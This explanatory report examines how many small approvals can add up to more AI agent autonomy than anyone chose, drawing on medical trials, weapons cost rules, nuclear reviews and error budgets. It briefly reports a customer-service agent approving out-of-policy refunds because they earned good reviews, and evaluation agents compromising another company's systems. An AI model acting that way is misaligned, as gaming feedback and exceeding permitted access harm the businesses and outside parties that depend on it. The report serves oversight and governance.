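# Reviewing the total autonomy given to AI systems: fixed baselines, autonomy budgets, expiry dates and reversible launches

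## How can many small approvals grant more autonomy than anyone decided on?

An AI agent is software built around a language model that takes actions as well as producing text, such as sending emails, issuing refunds and editing records. A company that runs an agent has to decide how much the agent may do before a person checks its work, and companies often decide this piece by piece. They let the agent do one more thing this month and another the next, each time asking whether the new version is much riskier than the one already running. After a year, the agent may be doing far more unsupervised than anyone would have agreed to at the start, even though every step passed its review. Medicine and medical device regulation have faced the same problem, and the ways they describe it also apply to AI agents.

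### Autonomy, capability and approval

Autonomy here means how much an AI system may do without a person deciding or checking each step, and capability means what the system is able to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. To show this, they describe five versions of one agent, all with the same model, tools and computer, and all given the same request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. In the least autonomous version, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. As autonomy increases, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs a sign-off. In the most autonomous version, the user is an observer with an activity log and an off switch.

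Data from actual use also suggest that autonomy can change separately from capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, but if capability alone had caused it, there should have been a jump at each release. Duration is a rough proxy for autonomy, and the figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Still, Anthropic seems right to conclude that autonomy is a property of a deployment, shaped by the model, the product's design and the users' habits. Experienced users auto-approve the agent's actions more often than new ones do, so a company's agent could come to work with less supervision even if the company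 launched nothing new.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A company that uses only these benchmarks learns what its agent could do, but little about what the company has allowed it to do.

A grant of autonomy is one decision that lets a system do more without supervision, such as adding a permission, raising a limit or removing an approval step. Incremental approval means judging each grant only by how much it changes the current version. A fixed baseline is a record of an earlier state of the system, its permissions and its safeguards, and it is not updated when later versions launch.

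US device regulation has something close to a fixed baseline. Older guidance from the FDA, which clears medical devices for sale, let manufacturers make a number of changes without a new submission, but at each change they had to compare the device with the one the FDA had most recently cleared, not with their own last modified version. The FDA's 2017 guidance keeps that comparison and, according to the law firm AGG's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, tells manufacturers to assess multiple changes both separately and together. The baseline moves only when the FDA clears a new submission.

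### Twelve launches of a support agent

A fictional company has a customer-support agent that at first only drafts replies, and a staff member reads and sends each one. The company estimates the agent's expected monthly harm by multiplying the chance of each kind of mistake by its cost and adding up the results. The initial estimate is $10,000. The launch rule permits a new version if its expected harm is no more than 10% above the current version's. The team launches a new version every month, and each launch raises expected harm by exactly 10%.

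| Launch | New grant | Rise over the version before | Expected harm (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends routine replies unchecked | 10% | 1.10 |
| 2 | Issues refunds up to $50 | 10% | 1.21 |
| 3 | Answers complaints unchecked | 10% | 1.33 |
| 4 | Issues refunds up to $500 | 10% | 1.46 |
| 5 | Edits customer accounts | 10% | 1.61 |
| 6 | Runs overnight with no staff on shift | 10% | 1.77 |
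| 7 | Cancels and replaces orders | 10% | 1.95 |
| 8 | Writes to customers first | 10% | 2.14 |
| 9 | Starts sub-agents to handle parts of a task | 10% | 2.36 |
| 10 | Lets sub-agents issue refunds | 10% | 2.59 |
| 11 | Awards credit for late deliveries | 10% | 2.85 |
| 12 | Closes disputes without a second opinion | 10% | 3.14 |

Every launch passes. If H₀ is the expected harm at the start and each of n launches raises it by a fraction r, then the harm at the end is

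Hₙ = H₀ × (1 + r)ⁿ

and 1.1 to the 12th power is 3.14. The company's $10,000 a month has become about $31,400. Adding up twelve rises of 10% would suggest an increase of 120%, but the true increase is 214%, because each launch takes its 10% of a larger amount.

If the company had applied the same 10% allowance to the level of harm at the start of the year, the second launch would have failed, with harm 21% above that level. A looser rule that let harm double since then would have stopped the eighth launch.

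These numbers are invented. Real launches would change harm by different amounts, some would reduce it, and teams would not have to use their whole allowance. The agent of launch 12 may also be worth having. If it handles five times the work, that may justify three times the harm. But reviewers approved twelve separate rises of 10%, and nobody at the company considered whether the total rise of 214% was justified.

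### Three causes

The first cause is that the reference point moves. Once a version passes review, reviewers compare the next version with that one, so they no longer count the harm it added.

Medical researchers call their form of this "biocreep". It arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, describe how a slightly worse treatment passes and becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials, so that care gets worse over time. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives a hypothetical chain of four treatments, each tested only against the one before, which are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of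 cardiology trials, raises the same concern about coronary stents and implantable valves when researchers test each generation only against the previous one and permit some loss each time.

To estimate how much protection a margin gives at a single step, Gladstone and Vach simulated each of 174 trials 10,000 times and looked at how often a treatment that passed was actually less effective than the standard. They had to assume how good new treatments generally are. Under their moderate assumption, in which 69% of the treatments entering trials are worse than the standard, the median trial had a 56% chance that a treatment it passed was worse. The trials still helped, because the average share of worse treatments fell from 69% among those entering to 52% among those passing. These results come from simulations of single comparisons, so they are not a measured decline across generations, let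 alone a fact about AI. They do show that a test with a tolerance can work as intended and still let through many small losses, and that lesson applies to AI approvals too.

Some proposals for governing autonomy also include incremental approval. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool or operating environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then repeat the procedure. They say the procedure could go faster when the update is minor and the body has already approved the prior version. This is sensible for one update, but as with the support company's launch rule, fifty minor updates could together add more autonomy than anyone decided to grant.

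The second cause is that no one is responsible for the agent's total autonomy. In the example, the refund limits might belong to the payments team, overnight running to operations and sub-agents to engineering. Each team can justify its own grants, but none is responsible for deciding when the agent as a whole has enough. In the opinion article *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority*, Chandra, the founder of an AI company, warns that individually permissible actions can add up to an exposure that nobody intended to approve. He wants a named person in the business to approve the agent's remit, review its performance and withdraw its access when necessary. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on agents in small and medium-sized companies, lists "agent sprawl", the emergence of many unmanaged agents, among the risks and recommends a register of agents with reviews by their owners.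 Both sources offer recommendations, and neither measures how common the problem is. A register would at least let the support company see what it has granted, but someone would still need the authority to refuse the next grant because of the previous eleven.

The same gap appears on a much smaller scale within a single agent run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that each step a model takes can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that no one would approve. Checking each action separately leaves the combined effect unchecked, just as checking each grant separately does at the support company.

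The third cause is that grants interact, as launches 4 and 5 show. If the agent can issue refunds but cannot edit accounts, a fraudster who fools it only sends money back to the real customer's card. If it can edit accounts but cannot issue refunds, he can change the payment details but collects nothing. With both permissions he can redirect the refund to himself, and from launch 6 he can do it at night, when no one is on shift. Twelve grants make 66 pairs, as well as larger combinations.

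*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) argues that more autonomy changes the structure of the risks as well as their size. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes how the risks change for agents that operate computer networks. When an agent can only read and advise, its errors mostly lead to wasted time and misleading explanations. Once it can execute changes, the main damage comes from unsafe changes, late reversals and actions that are hard to audit. In the support company, misreading an order can now lead to a wrong payment instead of a bad sentence in a draft.

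At least one reported case resembles the example. According to Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news item that relays reporting by CNBC, IBM found a customer-service agent approving refunds outside policy after such approvals had earned it good reviews. The agent could not have gone wrong in this way without both the power to approve refunds and access to the reviews.

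Interactions between permissions could also make 3.14 too low. The figure is right only if reviewers estimated each 10% correctly, counting the effects of every combination of permissions. If they tested each new permission on its own, the true total could be much higher.

### Would stricter reviews help?

A reviewer who tests the new grant together with all the standing ones has a fair chance of finding interactions such as the redirected refund. But a careless comparison of two software versions could make them look more alike than they are. The same happens in medical trials when participants cross over to the other treatment. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* cites an estimate that if 10% of participants cross over, the probability of claiming non-inferiority can rise from a nominal 2.5% to 8–10%.

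In the example, harm tripled even though every reviewer measured perfectly, because the reference point moved with each launch. A smaller allowance would slow this growth but not cap it. If the company halved the allowance to 5%, twelve launches would still multiply harm by 1.80, and launch 24 would take it past the old total of 3.14. To hold the whole year to a 10% rise, the company would need an allowance of about 0.8% per launch, and that works only for a team that launches exactly twelve times. Teams can also divide their launches. Under the 10% allowance, a change that adds 21% fails as one launch but passes as two of 10%, so a tighter rule also gives teams a reason to split changes into smaller launches.

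Reviewing each approval more strictly also doesn't make anyone responsible for the total autonomy granted. The payments team may examine the $500 refund limit closely, but it still isn't responsible for the system running overnight.

A ceiling on total autonomy must be measured against a fixed baseline. *A victim of its own progress*, on trials of migraine drugs, similarly recommends that researchers address biocreep by basing the margin at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials that first established the comparator drug, not only on that drug's result in a later head-to-head trial.

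### What small steps are good for

None of this shows that companies should grant autonomy in large steps. OpenAI makes the best-known case for small ones, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says that it moves forward in incremental steps, measuring and testing continuously, instead of working backward from hypothetical end states. The post is about releasing models to the public, but the reasoning applies at least as well to permissions within a product. At launch 1, the support company has no idea how customers will behave towards an agent that runs overnight with sub-agents. A review of such an agent would be guesswork then, but by launch 9 the company has eight months of records to draw on.

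Small steps also limit the harm from each mistake and make its cause easier to trace. If complaints jump the week after the refund limit rises to $500, the team knows which grant to check, but it wouldn't if twelve had gone live together. Some failures also appear only in use. The best recent evidence is OpenAI's 2026 post, which reports that limited, monitored internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, in time for it to pause access. Current business advice is similar. A software executive writing in TechRadar describes an agent's authority as a ladder on which the agent earns each rung, one process at a time, and can also move back down.

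Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's account of this policy tips it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection to where the burden of proof falls also applies to the support company, whose rule lets a launch go ahead unless somebody can show a rise of more than 10%. OpenAI itself put a limit on the policy in an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. Someone has to watch the overall balance to notice such a shift, because a comparison with last month's version will not reveal it.

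The argument for small steps is about how much to change at once, not what to compare the result with, so a company can keep the small steps and change the comparison. A remedy should therefore let the support company keep launching one grant at a time, learning from real use and tracing faults to their source. It would lose all of these benefits if it saved up twelve grants for one annual decision.

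Four remedies are meant to meet this standard. Few companies have tested them on AI products under these names, so much of the evidence comes from software operations, public law and procurement. In a periodic full review, the company assesses everything the agent may now do against a fixed baseline, which stops the reference point from moving and lets reviewers test grants in combination. An autonomy budget caps the total autonomy that an organization may grant in a period or have outstanding at one time, so somebody has to be responsible for the total. Under a sunset clause, a grant ends on a set date unless someone justifies it again, which keeps old grants from becoming a permanent part of the reference point. Reversible launches let the company withdraw a grant and restore the earlier way of working without unacceptable expense or disruption. They mainly address interactions that no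 one finds before launch, and they cannot recover a refund that the agent has already paid.

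## What does a full review against a fixed baseline catch, and who chooses the baseline?

The support company never compared its agent with a fixed baseline, and by the end of the year the expected harm was 3.14 times what it had been at the start. Full reviews would have prevented more or less of that growth depending on how often the company held them and what it compared the agent with.

### The procedure

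1. The company freezes a record of the agent, ideally at the first release. The record covers permissions (drafting replies), limits (no refunds), safeguards (a staff member reads every draft) and usage (how many customers the agent serves, and at what hours). Nobody edits it later.
2. When a review falls due, reviewers list every grant since that record. They include grants that came without a launch, such as staff who have begun to approve drafts unread.
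3. Reviewers assess the current agent as if the company were proposing to launch all of it today, in place of the agent in the record. They test the grants together.
4. They approve the agent as it stands, trim it (say, by lowering the refund limit) or withdraw grants until it fits under the cap.
5. If anyone changes the baseline, the company logs the old figure, the new figure, the reason and the name of the person who approved the change.

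A full review differs from another incremental approval because it treats the whole agent as one new launch. At launch 12, the support company's reviewers considered only whether the agent should close disputes without a second opinion. In a full review, they would decide whether to replace an agent that drafts replies with one that pays refunds of up to $500 at night, edits accounts and starts sub-agents that also pay refunds. They might well approve this combined change, but someone would have explicitly decided to make it.

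### How often to compare

Suppose the company caps expected harm at $15,000 a month, which is 50% above the level at the first release. Launches happen at the start of a month, and reviews happen at the end of a month.

| Comparison with the baseline | First failure | Expected harm (start = 1) | Harm above the cap by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every launch | Launch 5, before it goes live | 1.61 | None |
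| Every quarter | Month 6 | 1.77 | About $3,800 |
| Once a year | Month 12 | 3.14 | About $64,000 |

The quarterly review passes the agent in month 3, with harm at 1.33, and fails it in month 6. By the annual review, harm is about twice the cap. If each grant still accounts for its own 10%, the company has to withdraw two grants to get back under the cap in month 6, but eight if it waits until month 12.

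The number of launches that fit under a cap is easy to work out. If each launch raises harm by a fraction r, and the cap is a fraction c above the baseline, the number is

ln(1 + c) ÷ ln(1 + r), rounded down.

For a cap of 50% and launches of 10%, this gives 4.3, so four launches fit. The quarterly schedule fails because the first three launches use most of the room under the cap. A reviewer who did this calculation in month 3 would see that only one more launch fits, and would schedule the next review before launch 5 instead of waiting for month 6.

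The periodic review is still needed even if the company makes a comparison at every launch. That comparison multiplies together the teams' estimates, so it repeats their mistakes, including any interactions between grants that they missed. Only a fresh assessment of the whole agent will reveal these mistakes. The company could therefore do the arithmetic at every launch and the slower combined testing at intervals, if its reviewers have the time.

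### Four candidate baselines

The first release is only one possible baseline. The company could also use the version that passed the last full review, or the way staff did the work before there was an agent. Or it could set an absolute limit on harm that doesn't depend on what came before.

Two invented cases show how the baselines differ. Suppose mistakes by staff working without an agent caused $8,000 of harm a month, and the company sets its absolute standard at $15,000. The 50% cap applies to each of the other three baselines.

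In one case, safeguards have improved. Expected harm was $10,000 a month at first release. Better fraud checks had cut it to $6,000 by the last full review, but new grants have since raised it to $9,500. In the other case, the first release was unsafe because its drafts leaked customers' details. The company now realizes that the harm was $40,000 a month from the start. It was $42,000 at the last full review and is $50,000 today.

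| Baseline | Safeguards improved (now $9,500) | Original was unsafe (now $50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| First release | Passes (limit $15,000) | Passes (limit $60,000) |
| Last full review | Fails (limit $9,000) | Passes (limit $63,000) |
| Process before AI | Passes (limit $12,000) | Fails (limit $12,000) |
| Absolute standard | Passes (limit $15,000) | Fails (limit $15,000) |

The main merit of a first-release baseline is that it never moves. But a review against it accepts any problems that were there at the start, and a team can use up every gain from better safeguards and still pass. In the improved case, harm could rise from $6,000 to $15,000 before the agent failed a review.

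A comparison with the last full review reveals that climb early. Failing the agent at $9,500 is arguably too strict, because it is still safer than when it was released, though a rise of 58% since the last review deserves an explanation. The greater weakness is that this baseline moves, as it does under incremental approval, but in longer steps. An agent whose harm rises 50% between annual reviews passes every one of them and reaches 3.4 times its original harm after three years and 7.6 times after five.

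The human process that an agent replaces can serve as the baseline, as a placebo does in a drug trial, and customers would probably find it the most natural comparison. But the company has to measure that process before the agent takes over, and few companies count their staff's mistakes carefully. The comparison also gets harder to use over time, as staff leave and the work changes. Some agent activity, such as starting sub-agents overnight, has no human process to compare it with.

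The absolute standard gives a sensible result in both cases, but someone has to choose the threshold, and harm below it doesn't trigger a review. Harm could rise from $6,000 to $14,900 without anyone having to explain why.

So a company does better with more than one baseline. Comparisons with the first release and the last full review together catch slow and fast growth, and an absolute standard catches an agent that was never safe. Reviewers need the list of permissions as well as the harm figure. In the improved case, $9,500 is close to the original $10,000, but the present agent could do far more damage on a day when the fraud checks failed.

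### Why Congress added a second baseline for weapons costs

The United States has measured the cost growth of major weapons programs against two baselines for about twenty years. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, the Department of Defense must notify Congress when a program's cost per unit grows past set thresholds. The department originally measured growth only against the current baseline, an estimate that it could revise. According to a Department of Defense definition of the thresholds, Congress added the second baseline to stop programs from avoiding a report by "re-baselining" shortly before their cost growth reached 15%. "Resetting the baseline" is a clearer term, because "re-baselining" can also mean returning to the old baseline for a full review.

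Congress added the original baseline in its defense authorization act for fiscal year 2006. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), a study by Congress's audit office, gives the thresholds as follows.

| | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | At least 15% | At least 30% |
| Critical breach | At least 25% | At least 50% |

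The support company's launches show why the right-hand column matters. If the company reset its baseline at every launch, it would never reach 15%, because each launch adds only 10%. Measured against the original baseline, it would have a significant breach at launch 3 and a critical one at launch 5.

GAO found that 13 of the 17 breaches in the 2005 cost reports, the first to use the new comparison, were against the original baseline. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* adds that the change in the law moved 11 programs with no previous breach into the significant category. Their costs had already grown before the law changed.

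### What happened to the programs that failed

A significant breach leads only to a report. After a critical breach, the department must find the root cause and reassess the program's cost. Since 2009 it must also end the program unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that the program is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job and that the new cost estimates are reasonable. A program that continues loses its most recent milestone approval and must be restructured before it can regain it. This resembles the fourth step of the full review, with withdrawal as the default.

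In practice, the department rarely ends a program after a breach. From 1997 to 2009, GAO counted 74 breaches in 47 programs, of which 39 were critical. It names two programs that the department did not recertify: the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter and a Navy missile defense system. Five other programs with breaches ended, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. Eighteen programs breached more than once, and the Space Based Infrared System High, a satellite program, breached four times. For 2007 to 2015, the Congressional Research Service lists 24 critical breaches and names three programs that the department cancelled after a critical breach.

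Breaches averaged about 5.7 a year over the thirteen years from 1997 and 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). The law may have contributed little to this decline. In an earlier study, the Service reported that few analysts attributed the lower cost growth to the law, and it listed tighter budgets, fewer new programs and better estimating among the possible reasons. The evidence that the second baseline exposed hidden growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it held growth down. If a company's full reviews nearly always end in approval, it should likewise expect them to be better at exposing growth in autonomy than at limiting it.

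Timing explains some of this. Nearly 40% of the breaches GAO studied came after the decision to start production, when a program has fewer options for restructuring. During the original debate, one senator compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". The military's Joint Staff later added a tripwire that triggers a review of some programs when they run 10% over the current baseline or 25% over the original one. A similar 25% warning would have reached the support company at launch 3, two launches before it broke the cap.

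The result of a review also depends on the measure it uses. Nunn-McCurdy uses cost per unit, which changes with the number of units. When the Army cut its order for Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264, the cost per shell rose by nearly 200% while the program's total cost fell by 36%. An AI company could easily have the opposite problem. If the support agent's total harm tripled over a year while the number of customers it handled grew fivefold, its harm per customer would fall by more than a third. Reviewing several items as a group can also hide growth in one of them. The Congressional Research Service found that the procurement cost of each of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown by about 23% or 24%, but the program that contained them had no breach. Similarly, a company's agents could pass a review as a group even if one of them had far outgrown its baseline.

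### Resetting the baseline

Resetting the baseline defeats a full review because growth the company has not justified becomes the new starting point. Suppose the support company checks every launch against the baseline. Launch 5 fails at 1.61, but managers approve it and make 1.61 the new baseline. Launches 6 to 9 then pass. Launch 10 fails, managers approve it and reset the baseline again, and launches 11 and 12 pass. The company has recorded two exceptions but still ends the year at 3.14, the same level it reached without a baseline.

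The Nunn-McCurdy rules have a weakness of this kind. Under the U.S. Code, the department may replace a program's original baseline only if cost growth has passed the critical threshold. This prevents small, convenient resets, but it allows a reset for the programs whose costs have grown most.

Congress itself reset some baselines when it introduced the rule. Under a note in the U.S. Code, if a program was already more than 50% over its original baseline, its current baseline would count as the original from then on. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reported that the F-22A fighter was more than 50% over its original baseline and still had no breach. There was a case for the reset, since reporting dozens of old overruns at once might have obscured the new ones. Congress also limited the damage by requiring every later report on such a program to show the first baseline,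 unadjusted, beside its replacement.

An AI company could easily copy that requirement. Sometimes it will have good reason to reset the baseline, for instance because the product now does a different job or because the original estimate was wrong. GAO found in 2008 that weapons programs often underestimated development costs at the start, in some cases by 30 to 40%. If the support agent's initial harm was estimated at $10,000 but was really $14,000, reviewers who compare the two figures will find a 40% rise that no launch caused. Correcting the estimate is right, but the log should keep both numbers so that later readers can judge whether the change was justified.

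### Who should choose

The teams that launch grants should not choose the baseline or decide when to reset it, because they have an interest in the result. In the two invented cases, a team whose safeguards had improved could pass by choosing the first release, and a team with an unsafe original could pass by choosing either of the agent's own earlier versions.

The weapons rules only partly divide these powers. Congress sets the thresholds and defines the original baseline, but the Defense Department estimates the costs and certifies its own programs. *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, a proposal from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, would require the Secretary of Defense to get Congress's explicit approval before continuing a program after a critical breach, either the first time or after some number of breaches. That is reasonable given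 the record of recertification.

Inside a company, the nearest equivalent is a person or committee that is not responsible for the product's growth and can refuse a launch. They should choose the baselines and the cap before the first review, because anyone who chooses after seeing the results can pick a comparison that lets the launch pass. Product teams would still supply the estimates, since they know the agent best, but somebody else should check those estimates.

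### Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear plants

Nuclear regulation treats the baseline differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) recommends reviewing all important aspects of a plant's safety at regular intervals, typically every ten years. The review is meant to assess the cumulative effects of ageing, modifications, operating experience and technical developments, many of which operators have already reviewed one at a time.

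A draft revision of the IAEA guide describes assessing a nuclear plant's design and operation against current safety standards and practices. An old plant is therefore not judged by the rules of the year it opened, so the review can catch a design that was unsafe from the start. Standards that rise over time also let operators learn from accidents elsewhere. This approach works less well for AI agents at present, because a company has few settled standards to use and may have to write its own.

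The IAEA guide calls routine reviews, including reviews of individual modifications, and special reviews after major events the primary means of ensuring safety. The periodic review supplements them. A full review of an AI agent should likewise supplement launch reviews and incident investigations. The IAEA's ten-year interval is too long for an AI agent, since the support agent's expected harm tripled in one year.

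### OpenAI's workload-by-workload return

OpenAI came close to a full review of part of its operations in the summer of 2026, after agents running one of its cybersecurity evaluations compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited and more secure way to execute code, then went through the jobs one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume. Some returned under the new controls and others needed further changes.

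Over the following weeks OpenAI also raised the standard that workloads had to meet. It required stronger isolation for those running untrusted code, and designed its network controls so that one compromise would not by itself open a route to the internet or other internal networks. It cut standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The strictest rules applied to cyber-related work and to Astra, a model then in development. On August 7, OpenAI had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to meet the new standard.

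OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, after putting the new requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). At the start of September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

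In the IAEA's terms, OpenAI's review looks more like a special review after a major event than a periodic one. The Hugging Face incident prompted the original stop, and OpenAI's account mentions no fixed baseline, no list of everything it had granted since an earlier date and no schedule for repeating the review. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Concern about Astra was a second reason for them, and the measures went well beyond repairing the evaluation that had failed. The review covered research systems, not the autonomy of products in use. Reviewing workloads individually can also miss what they might do together, although the network controls address part of that problem.

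Two features of the exercise are still worth copying. First, work that had been running stayed off until someone showed that it met the standard, which reverses the burden of proof in the support company's launch rule. Second, the exercise exposed a gap in old safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that it had focused on monitoring the work it thought riskiest and had not monitored every run that used tools. In a full review, reviewers list workloads next to safeguards, which would have shown that gap without an incident.

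OpenAI chose the new standard itself and judged its own workloads against it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines which capabilities require stronger safeguards. The old framework dated mostly from 2023 and probably needed revising. OpenAI says it intends to involve external organizations as its approach develops, but it had not yet given any of them the power to approve a workload's return or reject a change to the standard.

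## How do error budgets work in software operations, and what carries over to AI autonomy?

A full review relies on estimates of harm, and the people who make the estimates often want to launch. Teams that run large online services have a check that leaves less room for argument. They agree in advance how often the service may fail, count the failures, and stop releasing changes when the count exceeds that limit. Engineers call the allowance an error budget. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have written about it at length.

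### Google's example policy

An error budget starts from a service level objective (SLO), which is a target for how often a service should work. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, sets out the rules for a fictional mobile game. Its SLO is that 99.9% of requests succeed. If the game receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, its error budget is

(1 − 0.999) × 1,000,000 = 1,000 errors.

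As long as errors over the past four weeks stay within the budget, the team releases changes as usual. If they exceed it, the team halts all changes except fixes for security problems and the most urgent faults until the service is back within its SLO. Thurgood writes that the freeze is not a punishment. It should give the team time to work on reliability and should reduce failures, since changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

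The team must spend that time on reliability if its own bug or procedural mistake used up the budget. It may keep developing features if the cause was a company-wide network fault, or an outage at another team that has frozen its own releases.

A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget (more than 200 errors here) requires a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong. The postmortem must include at least one top-priority repair. If people disagree about the calculation or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides. The policy itself is due for review about a year after its approval.

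### Why the number can settle an argument

Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, describes the conflict that error budgets are meant to end. Developers want to launch features, and operations staff want nothing to break while they are on duty. Operations staff add launch reviews, which can grow to check for every past cause of an outage. Developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which avoid the review.

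The support company's launch rule gave teams a similar reason to split their launches. An error budget counts failures instead of launches, so a team gains nothing by splitting or renaming a change if it still causes the same number of errors.

According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, product managers choose the SLO and a monitoring system measures the result. Both teams therefore accept the standard before they know whose launch it will stop. In Murphy's interview *In Conversation*, Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded Google's reliability teams, says that his engineers measure and enforce but do not judge whether a launch is well tested, because the developers know far more about that.

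Developers can launch without asking permission while the service is within its budget, and reliability engineers can stop launches when it isn't, without first having to win an argument about risk. Treynor Sloss also describes a benefit he hadn't expected, which arises because several small teams often work on one service. A developer who doesn't want another team's poorly tested feature to use up the budget a week before her own launch has a reason to press the teams' manager for more testing. At the support company, a shared budget would give the payments, operations and engineering teams a reason to care about one another's errors.

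The arrangement depends on someone having the authority to stop a launch. Google acknowledges in the first chapter that developers might not accept a freeze for the rest of a quarter unless their management requires it. A team that has trouble launching can also loosen the SLO, which increases the budget. This is sometimes right, since users may not notice the difference between 99.99% and 99.999%. But it is much like resetting a baseline, so the company should log it the same way.

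### Do teams really stop releasing?

There seems to be no published count of how often teams exceed their error budgets and how often they then freeze releases. The closest source is *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020), a survey of 572 professionals that Google produced with the publisher O'Reilly. Of the respondents, 42% were in North America and 35% in Europe. Only 46% used SLOs, and the share is probably lower in companies generally, because all the respondents had an interest in software development and operations.

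Of the respondents with SLOs, 90% reported taking some action when a service missed its target. The most common action, at 73%, was non-disciplinary and internal, which could mean anything from a meeting to a freeze. A footnote excludes the 10% of SLO users who chose none of the listed answers, so it is unclear what the 90% is a share of. The survey shows that most SLO users say they react to a miss, but it does not show how many impose a freeze, and it did not ask how they used error budgets.

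McCoy and Forsgren also include accounts of two Google customers. One, the oil-technology company Schlumberger, describes a 30-day feature freeze for services that use up their budgets, but does not say how many freezes it has imposed. Even with a count, success stories that a vendor selects would be weak evidence.

Treynor Sloss told Murphy that launch freezes at Google happen "very rarely, but it does happen". He believes this is because developers keep within their budgets, but managers could also be finding ways around the freeze. Google's own guidance describes several.

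*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) works through hypothetical cases under a more lenient policy than Thurgood's, though the two were published in the same month. In one case, a bad release by another team makes half of all requests fail for an hour. That uses 70% of the 30-day budget, and ordinary background errors take the total over the limit. Releases still continue if the engineers know the cause and think it unlikely to recur. The policy is meant to favor development speed, so a freeze requires both an exhausted budget and an unexplained cause.

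Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, call a freeze a last resort. If one outage uses up a month's budget in a day, they note, the rule implies a month's freeze, which "may not be acceptable". A team could instead spend 50% of its time on reliability, up from 5%, until the service recovers. They also describe a "silver bullet", which lets product managers override a freeze for a critical feature. They want its use to be rare and burdensome, with each use treated as a failure that requires a postmortem. A more basic difficulty, according to a companion post by Google Cloud (2018), is that the executives who pay for the software may think its users should tolerate less reliability in return for faster development.

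Companies may also become less willing to enforce a budget when things are going well. In a podcast from Google, Treynor Sloss calls reliability important but "only occasionally urgent". He says a company with few outages spends less and less time on reliability until it has a string of them, and then needs 18 months to rebuild, if it is lucky.

A company that copies the idea should therefore expect pressure for exceptions. It should define the allowed exceptions in advance, make each one hard to obtain, and record every overspend and what followed, since nobody seems to have published such a count. It should also plan for the end of a freeze. Hilton and colleagues report that when Google freezes a service over an event such as Black Friday, they expect an unusual number of failures the following week, as the backlog of changes reaches users. A support company that released three delayed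 grants of autonomy together would have the same problem.

### An error budget for the support agent

Suppose the support agent handles 20,000 conversations every four weeks. Most parts of Thurgood's policy have an obvious equivalent.

| The game service | The support agent |
|---|---|
| 99.9% of requests succeed | 99% of conversations contain no error that somebody has to correct |
| 1,000 errors allowed in four weeks | 200 errors allowed in four weeks |
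| Overspending halts changes, except urgent and security fixes | Overspending halts new grants of autonomy, except those that an urgent or security fix needs |
| An incident of more than 200 errors requires a postmortem | An incident of more than 40 errors requires a postmortem |
| The chief technology officer settles disputes | An executive who is not responsible for the agent's growth settles disputes |
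| The policy has a revisit date | The policy has a revisit date |

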